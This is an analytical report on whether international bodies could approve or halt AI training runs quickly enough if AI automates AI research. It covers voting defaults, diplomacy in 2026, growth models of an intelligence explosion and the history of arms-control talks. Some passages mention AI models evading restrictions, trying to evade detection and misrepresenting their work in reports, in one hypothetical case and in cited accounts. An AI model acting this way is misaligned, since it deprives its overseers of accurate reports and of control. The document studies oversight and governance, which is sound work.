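# Whether international decision-making can keep pace with automated AI research

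## What an international body would have to decide

AI companies train a new model by running very large amounts of data through thousands of chips, often for months. The company usually decides alone when to start. Some governments, scientists and company heads want an international body to have a say in that decision, because the most capable models could do harm far outside the country where they were built. Arranging this gets harder as AI systems take over building new AI systems, since training runs may then follow one another faster than diplomats can meet.

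Suppose a company has a model that writes code, designs experiments and interprets the results about as well as the company's own researchers. The company wants to use thousands of copies to develop the next model, and the chips to run them will be available on Monday. The current model did mostly well in safety tests, but in a handful of trials it got around a restriction and left this out of its report. The company's engineers believe they can train this behavior out of the next model. An international body has the test results and must decide whether to let the company proceed.

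Such test results are realistic. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The implications for the next model are much less clear. The members cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they have to judge it from its predecessor and the company's plan. An approval is hard to reverse once the new model exists and someone can copy or steal it. If the members refuse, the company loses money and perhaps its lead, and the refusal achieves little if a rival in a non-member state carries on.

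The company in this example wants to do successor training, in which existing AI models do much or all of the research and engineering for a new model. People may still set the goals and approve the budget, but they no longer do most of the other work.

Successor training matters so much because it could start a software feedback loop. AI improves partly through more and better chips, and partly through better software, meaning better training methods, better data and ways of getting more out of the same chip. Making more chips requires factories and power stations that take years to build, whereas better software requires ideas, code and experiments, which AI models would now supply. A model may find a better training method, which the company uses to train a better model, which may then find further improvements. This cycle can continue without any new chips, but it might also stall, since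 experiments use up computing time and the easy improvements may run out. Researchers disagree about the likely speed multiple, which is how many times faster AI would progress than it does today.

When AI models help develop their successors, the time between requests to an international body could shrink with each generation. Its members would still need roughly as long to read the file, consult their governments and vote. If they take two months, the model described in the file may no longer be the one doing the research.

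### Making rules, approving runs and halting them

"Should an international body control AI training?" bundles together three decisions, and they put very different demands on the body that takes them.

Making the rules is the slowest kind of decision and the most familiar. The members agree on which training runs need attention, which tests a company must carry out and what happens if it fails them. The usual way to pick out the runs is by the amount of computing they use, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Treaty bodies, which states create by international agreement with fixed membership and voting rules, do this kind of work regularly. A year's delay in making a rule need not be a disaster if the rule is in place before anyone needs it. But rules can become outdated. If better software gets more ability out of each FLOP, a limit that at first covered every dangerous run will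 later miss some, and the software feedback loop would speed that up.

When deciding whether to approve a training run in advance, the body judges one company's plan. The new model does not exist while the members deliberate, because training has not begun. Delay hurts the company, and the company will tell the members so. The body needs people who can read a training plan and identify what is missing from it. It needs enough of them to keep requests from piling up, because a long queue creates pressure to approve requests without careful review.

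Delay has the opposite effect when the body is deciding whether to halt a run that has gone wrong, because training continues while the members talk. The relevant measure is the decision delay, the time from the first sign of danger to the moment a halt takes physical effect. In that time, somebody inside the company has to notice the sign and report it, the body has to meet and agree, and its order has to travel through a national government to the people who can shut down the chips. A fast vote is of little help if the report took three weeks to arrive. Multiplying the decision delay by the speed multiple gives a rough measure of how much progress, counted at today's pace, happens before the halt takes effect.

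Distinguishing the three clears up some arguments. Rule-making is slow, since treaties take years to negotiate, but an existing council might still act fast enough to stop a run. Ambassadors can gather overnight in a crisis, but they may still fail to agree, and the outcome then depends on what the rules say about disagreement.

### Who wins when the members disagree

Under consensus, any member can block a decision by objecting. A veto gives that power to particular members only. A simple majority rule requires more than half the votes, and a supermajority rule requires a larger share, commonly two thirds or three quarters.

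These rules don't settle what happens when the body fails to decide, so it also needs a default. A default-off rule forbids training above a set limit unless the body approves it, while a default-on rule allows training unless the body stops it. If the body is silent or deadlocked, training above the limit is therefore blocked under the first rule and may proceed under the second.

In this example, a council of five states is considering the company's request. Large treaty bodies often leave decisions between full meetings to a small executive council like this one. Three members want the run to go ahead and two want to stop it. The rules change in what follows, but the members and their opinions stay the same.

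| Votes needed to act | Default-off: the council votes on approving the run | Default-on: the council votes on stopping the run |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Three approve. The run proceeds. | Two vote to stop it. The run proceeds. |
| Four of five | Three approve, one too few. No run. | Two vote to stop it. The run proceeds. |
| Consensus | Two object to approval. No run. | Three object to stopping it. The run proceeds. |

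If all five members vote and a simple majority is enough, the default makes no difference, because one side always has the three votes it needs. If the council needs four votes, any three-to-two split leaves the default in place. So if the default is to let a run proceed, it would proceed even if three members wanted to stop it.

The more agreement a body requires, the more often the default decides the outcome. If all five members of a body vote, they can split in six ways, from five–nil to nil–five. The default settles none of these under a simple majority rule, two when four votes are needed, and four under consensus. Abstentions make the default apply more often. If two members want the run, two oppose it and one has no instructions from home, the default applies even under a simple majority rule. In an emergency, at least one ambassador is likely to lack instructions.

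The default also determines which states can use an objection to get their way. If decisions require consensus and the rule is default-on, so that a run continues unless the body halts it, the state that hosts the company can protect the run by objecting to any halt. If the rule is default-off, so that the run needs approval, any rival of that state can block it by objecting. Negotiators know this, which is one reason to expect the default to be among the hardest clauses to write in any agreement.

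### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body can approve or halt a training run. The UN Security Council comes closest, because the UN Charter allows it to issue orders binding on all member states once it finds a threat to international peace. An order to stop a training run would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members, who include the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. In practice, training runs can proceed unless the Council orders a stop, and either country can block that order.

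When the Council took up AI on 23 September 2026, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Xinhua reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed, among other things, systems for states to assess the most advanced models. These proposals would give a deciding body better facts, but they would not make the decisions. The newer UN bodies do not make decisions either. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement between countries.

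Two days before the Council met, a group of leaders had asked for something closer to a deciding body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries 22 names from twenty states and the European Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call, which concerns frontier models (the most advanced at a given time), asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

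Such an institution would make rules, but its only power over approving or halting a run would be to call a meeting. The Call's capability thresholds would act as triggers, which are measurable events, fixed in advance, that start a review or a halt. In this case they would start only a discussion, and the Call doesn't specify what the states could do once they met or how many would have to agree. It also asks companies to accept mandatory testing before a model is deployed. That would benefit the public, but it can miss successor training, because a model can spend months inside the company building its replacement before any customer uses it.

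The bigger gap is that neither the United States nor China has endorsed the statement, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) pointed out. France, Britain, Japan and India haven't either. Others can still endorse it.

The United States and China have instead been talking directly to each other. They held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and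 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

A working channel could shorten the first part of the decision delay, the time it takes for news of trouble to reach the other government. The governments would still have to decide what to do, though, and a company starting a successor run might not count as an incident, since nothing has gone wrong yet. More than six weeks after the agreement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

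Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing risks little by taking this position as long as Washington rejects it, so it is weak evidence of what China would accept if a UN body were about to halt a Chinese run.

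Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but its account describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports,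 has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would make the remark an objection to strict rules of any kind, national or international. Either version rules out a treaty body with power over American companies.

The firmest result from Shenzhen was the leaders' agreement, as Bessent described it afterwards, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement does not cover AI training. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department acted alone to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The two leaders' next chance to go further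 is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

At the UN, even a modest text now divides the members. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. The president of the European Commission had signed the Call two months before, so support for some international institution does not translate into support for any particular UN text. The draft passed because such committees decide by a simple majority of those voting yes or no. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 of those 136 votes, and consensus would have required the 57 not to object. A vote to switch off a named company's training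 run would presumably be harder to win than this one, which was about hosting discussions.

### Five answers

Governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). There are five competing positions on the narrower question of how anyone could decide in time.

- Leave the decision to national governments, which already have legal power over the companies and the data centres on their soil and can use it without waiting for a vote abroad.
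- Grant a delegated emergency power, so that one official or a small organ can halt a run at once and the members vote afterwards.
- Rely on a standing expert committee, a permanent panel of specialists who follow the technology all year and can advise on a technical question, or decide it, without starting from nothing.
- Adopt a default-off rule, so that a slow or deadlocked body holds a run back simply by failing to approve it.
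- Slow the research itself through pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced systems improve, so that whoever has to decide gets more time; Amodei has called for this, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the idea without helping to work out the details, Stokel-Walker writes.

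## How fast automated AI research could move

All five positions depend on how far AI would advance while decision-makers deliberate. If a council takes two months to decide, AI would make the progress that now takes four months if research moved at twice today's pace, or 20 months if it moved at ten times today's pace. Researchers can defend either pace on current evidence.

### A tenfold speed-up within a year and a half

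Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the high figures should be taken seriously. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress fast enough to fit years of advances into months or less. The group includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that once AI does all the research, the pace could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

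The estimate depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A short derivation shows why $r$ matters so much.

Let $S$ be the level of software, which doubles when a company needs only half the computing to get the same result. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour and $g$ the proportional rate at which $S$ grows. Then

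$$g = c\,L^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers double the pace, and if it is smaller they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly the good ideas run out. If it equals 1, each doubling of $S$ halves the pace that a given staff can keep up.

While people do the research, $L$ rises only as fast as the company can hire. Full automation ties $L$ to the software itself, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Labour then grows in proportion to $S$, and the equation becomes

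$$g = c'\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

with a new constant $c'$. Since $S$ grows at the proportional rate $g$, the pace itself changes at the rate

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = (\lambda-\beta)\,g^{2} = \beta\,(r-1)\,g^{2}, \qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If $r$ equals 1, the right-hand side is zero and progress continues at a steady rate. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research. If $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates, and because $g$ is squared, it accelerates more the faster it already is.

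To estimate $r$, Chan and colleagues rely on the economists' method of fitting such equations to historical data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied it to three subfields of AI research in 2025 and found central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the three, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so $r$ is about 1.4 and $\lambda-\beta$ is 0.39. Each doubling of $S$ therefore multiplies the pace by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

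Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a 2025 estimate of how fast software currently improves. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Reaching a tenfold pace requires about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the same equation, the pace doubles only after nine or ten months, reaches five times the starting pace after about 15 months and ten times after 17, and becomes infinite after 19. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an infinite pace is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in order and chips can only run so fast. The equation must stop being accurate before month 19, but nobody knows how much earlier.

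The 17-month estimate is also much less certain than it looks. With $\beta$ held at 1.01, the pace would increase tenfold in about 9 months if $r$ is 1.9, but in about 31 months if $r$ is 1.2. The 90% credible intervals around the three central estimates are wider still, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of them include values below 1, where there would be no acceleration.

The average value of $\lambda$, 1.40, is also suspiciously high, since it implies that doubling the researchers would more than double the pace. The growth theory behind these models normally caps $\lambda$ at 1 because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Computing grew quickly in the same years as research staff, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason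 why the true $r$ could be lower. The forecast depends on how one corrects for it. If $\lambda$ falls to 1 and $r$ stays the same, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months, but if $\beta$ stays the same instead, $r$ drops just below 1 and the explosion disappears.

The pace could also be higher than estimated. Most estimates of $r$ leave out improvements made after a model's main training phase, and counting copies undervalues a smarter model, because one brilliant researcher may achieve what a huge number of mediocre ones cannot. The calculation also assumes that research starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if expert-level models cost about as much to run as current ones. Leading companies now employ thousands. A company that acquired such a workforce would presumably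 speed up immediately, unless something other than labour was holding it back.

### How much of the research AI already does

The 17 months would start only when AI does all the research. No company has reached that point yet, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on their progress towards it. Both sell coding tools, so they have some interest in showing that these tools work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it counts lines and ignores quality. Engineers also use AI for tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,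 gives as one reason why measures of speed tend to exceed measures of value. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

AI research also takes judgment, and the evidence on that is more mixed than the evidence on coding. In one experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety on which two human researchers had closed 23% of a measured performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest the next step. Its best model's suggestion was better than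 the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic's later figures suggest that automation is moving fast. Chan and colleagues, citing a September 2026 company publication, report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

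OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of one AI agent running. An agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a person, so the ratio doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of the research. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

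OpenAI now says it has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If OpenAI meets its goal and the result amounts to full automation, the 17 months would end in August 2029. Treating the result as full automation is generous, because the company expects its automated researcher to work under human supervision.

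None of this measures how much faster the models themselves are improving, which METR studied at Anthropic. Its staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, but fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

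Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The pace of AI progress can also change for reasons that have little to do with automation. The best score on a broad capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to models trained to reason step by step.

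A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Capabilities grow through better software and more chips, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Software progress needs both labour and computing for experiments, and if the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra very roughly estimates that labour has to speed up around tenfold. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and quotes Anthropic as saying that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the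 gain the company was then observing.

These disagreements would matter greatly to anyone drafting a trigger. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If a treaty had required a review once AI doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic and METR might have disagreed about whether one was due, even though they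 had much of the same evidence.

### What could hold the loop back

The growth equation leaves out computing power, and AI research uses a great deal of it. Researchers find better training methods partly by thinking and partly by running experiments on chips. If a million AI researchers have to share the chips that a thousand people used before, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

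Whether automated researchers would have to wait for computing power depends on how well research effort can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, clever design can make up for a shortage of experiments. When it is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other, so adding researchers alone soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so they could observe how far the companies shifted from researchers to computing.

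Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. When they counted computing in the ordinary way, $\sigma$ came out at 2.58, which would allow the software feedback loop to keep accelerating. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest current models, which need more computing as those models grow, $\sigma$ came out at about zero, so extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing. Better software doesn't solve this on its own, because it reduces the computing needed for the experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. In this second case, the loop could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

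The data are too limited to settle which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no company-by-company figures on how much computing goes into research. Instead, they took a ratio of one to three between research and training from one report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and every year. They acknowledge that, for the second model, this comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The estimate that is more pessimistic about a fast loop therefore rests on the weaker data. Chan and colleagues don't dismiss that estimate, but they point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that AI might get better at this. They call for more data.

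Inputs besides computing could also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and data, as well as the computing needed for the training runs themselves. Data could be a problem soon, since Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will be too small to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies have partly got around this in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a model's own attempts. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, because a test can show whether a new method makes training faster. This is harder in biology, where checking an idea can take weeks in a laboratory.

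Tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit the speed-up. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest has to wait for them, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does its nine tenths instantly. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck because AI produces code faster than people can review it.

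How long such a ceiling lasts depends on whether AI takes over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. More efficient AI supplies more research labour from the same chips, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A company that improved only efficiency could end up with an enormous number of AI researchers and the same few human reviewers. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it can't be used to predict whether a company that automated every task would face them.

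The largest training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each round of the loop needs a new run of that length, a company can complete at most four rounds a year, however many researchers it has.

Ord argues that progress can approach infinite speed only if the generation time, meaning the time it takes to go once around the loop of AI improving AI, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this very unlikely. Some loops can take seconds, such as rewriting the program that controls how a model uses its tools, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Ord therefore expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over from people, settle at a much faster rate once generations cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

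This makes a runaway explosion less likely, but a slow council would still have trouble keeping up. Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year. With four training runs a year, each new model would have to contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace. An international body would receive few requests, but each would concern a model much further beyond anything its members had seen. Companies can also improve a finished model with further rounds of shorter training, or find ways to shorten the main run. Rules that count only large new runs would miss improvements from further training, and shorter main runs would make requests more frequent.

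AI may also be poor at coming up with research ideas, which would slow the loop. Anthropic reports that its models still fall well short of people at choosing goals, and that research taste (knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach) remains a human advantage for now. It says it is unclear whether today's training methods could produce that judgment at all. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Models also fall short on some narrower work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

 

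The loop could start even if the models' judgment is weak. Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly through many small improvements, and its models are good at finding them. Still, the gaps suggest that full automation, the starting point of Chan and colleagues' calculation, is further off than the figures on code imply. More recent models also fall short on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch tried six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

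Today's AI systems also sometimes misrepresent their own work, according to Chan and colleagues. This should worry anyone who has to approve a training run, because if AI both does the research and drafts the file that goes to an international body, the file may misrepresent that research.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are sceptical for a broader reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming it ends in superintelligence. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

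The gap matters for the speed of the loop because choosing what to research is among the most open-ended kinds of work. Slow adoption by organisations matters less for a body that approves training runs. Hospitals and ministries may take years to adopt a new model, which gives governments time to deal with lost jobs or bad medical advice. It gives them no extra time if the model is dangerous inside the company that built it, where adoption takes days.

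### Progress made during a delay

With $M$ for the speed multiple and $D$ for the delay, the rough measure of progress made in the meantime is

$$P = M \times D$$

At a multiple of ten, a 90-day review spans 900 days of today's progress, or about two and a half years.

One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks take a person. Anthropic puts this at about 12 hours for one of its models from early 2026, with a doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would double seven and a half times during a two-and-a-half-year review, from 12 hours to more than 2,000, or about a working year. These tests cover a fairly narrow range of computer tasks, so the calculation illustrates the possible scale of change and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

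The tenfold figure applies to software alone. If Cotra is right that software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, then software accounts for between half and two thirds of current progress. Speeding it up tenfold while chips improve at their usual rate would make overall progress about 5.5 to 7 times as fast. The 90-day review would then still span 16 to 21 months of progress at the current rate.

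The simple product goes wrong in the other direction if the multiple rises during the delay. If it climbed steadily from 10 to 20 over the 90 days, the average would be 15, and the review would span 3.7 years instead of 2.5. In general one has to add up the multiple over every day of the delay:

$$P = \int_0^D M(t)\,dt$$

In Chan and colleagues' equation, the time left before the pace becomes infinite is 19 months divided by the current multiple. The table applies this to a three-month review to show how large the error can become.

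| Speed multiple when the review starts | Progress if the multiple stays fixed | Progress if it rises as in the equation | Multiple when the review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3.3 months | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 7 months | 2.9 |
| 5 | 15 months | 30 months | 24 |
| 10 | 30 months | No finite answer | The equation breaks down after about 58 days |

The simple product is close enough at low multiples. At a multiple of five it misses half the progress, and at ten the equation fails before the review is over. If Ord is right that the pace eventually settles at a fast but steady rate, the product is least reliable while the pace is still rising and becomes accurate again once it settles. Unfortunately, a council would most need an accurate estimate while the pace is rising.

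It would be hard to tell whether an intelligence explosion was under way. Ord shows that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule one out, and suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate a speedup of about two times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If progress had been ten times as fast as it is today, those eleven weeks would have brought about two years of progress at today's pace.

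## The case for leaving the decision to national governments

Host governments, especially the United States and China, could order a company to stop without waiting for an international council to agree. The strongest evidence for leaving the decision to them is that governments have taken a long time to agree on limits for other dangerous technologies.

### Treaty talks since the 1990s

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the UN's permanent forum for negotiating arms treaties. Its 65 members decide by consensus, and they have completed no treaty since the 1990s. The members recognised a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations in a March 2022 decision, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Two years later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called their deadlock unacceptable, according to Global Issues'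 *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024).

The Conference on Disarmament last came close to agreement on the treaty banning nuclear tests, which its members negotiated between 1994 and 1996 (Johnson, *Unfinished Business*, 2009). In August 1996 the chairman of the talks reported no consensus, although many delegations were ready to accept the text despite their concerns (UN Information Service, *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told*, 1996). India was the main objector. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and which adopted the treaty three weeks later by 158 votes to 3.

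Bypassing India did not remove the veto, though. The treaty comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any of them can block it indefinitely. UN Geneva (2016) reported that eight had still not ratified it in May 2016, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, nuclear tests have almost stopped, which suggests that a treaty can influence governments before it legally binds them.

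The countries that review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every few years also work by consensus. Their latest conference ended in May 2026 without consensus after its president tried four drafts, and they have gone 16 years without agreeing on an outcome, according to Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026).

The talks closest to AI are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The convention's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). At their 2021 review conference they failed to agree on steps towards new law, although a clear majority had consistently asked for it, according to the campaign group UNA-UK. In 2023 they gave an expert group a new mandate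 that provided for ten days of meetings a year, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. That makes about 30 scheduled days of meetings in three years.

More meeting days would not have saved the review conference that followed in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference's text grew weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Under the draft at 2 a.m. on Saturday, members would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the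 mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Løvold works for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty and blames the United States as well as Russia, but the outcome is not in dispute. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, those two extra years of talks would span twenty years of progress.

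### Deciding under a treaty that already exists

These talks were all attempts to make new rules. A body that already has its rules and powers can decide much faster, as the UN Security Council has shown.

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The UN Security Council met in New York the same day and adopted Resolution 82, which called for an end to the fighting and a North Korean withdrawal, by nine votes to none. Two days later it recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The Soviet Union could have vetoed both resolutions, but it was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the Council could do little more about the war.

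North Korea also ignored the resolution. The Council had decided in less than a day, but the war lasted three years. A Council order to stop a training run would face the same problem unless the host government was willing to carry it out.

When the Security Council took up Syria, the veto holder was present. In October 2011, Russia and China blocked a resolution condemning the Syrian government's crackdown on protesters, and by July 2023 Russia had vetoed more than a dozen drafts on Syria, often with China. The Council was using the same Charter and much the same procedure as in 1950. An order to halt a run in a country without a veto or a powerful protector might pass as quickly as the Korean resolution did, but the United States and China could veto any order against their own companies.

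An existing multilateral body can decide in hours if nobody with a veto objects, but creating a new one takes years, and none has yet been created for AI. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than "multilateral bodies are too slow".

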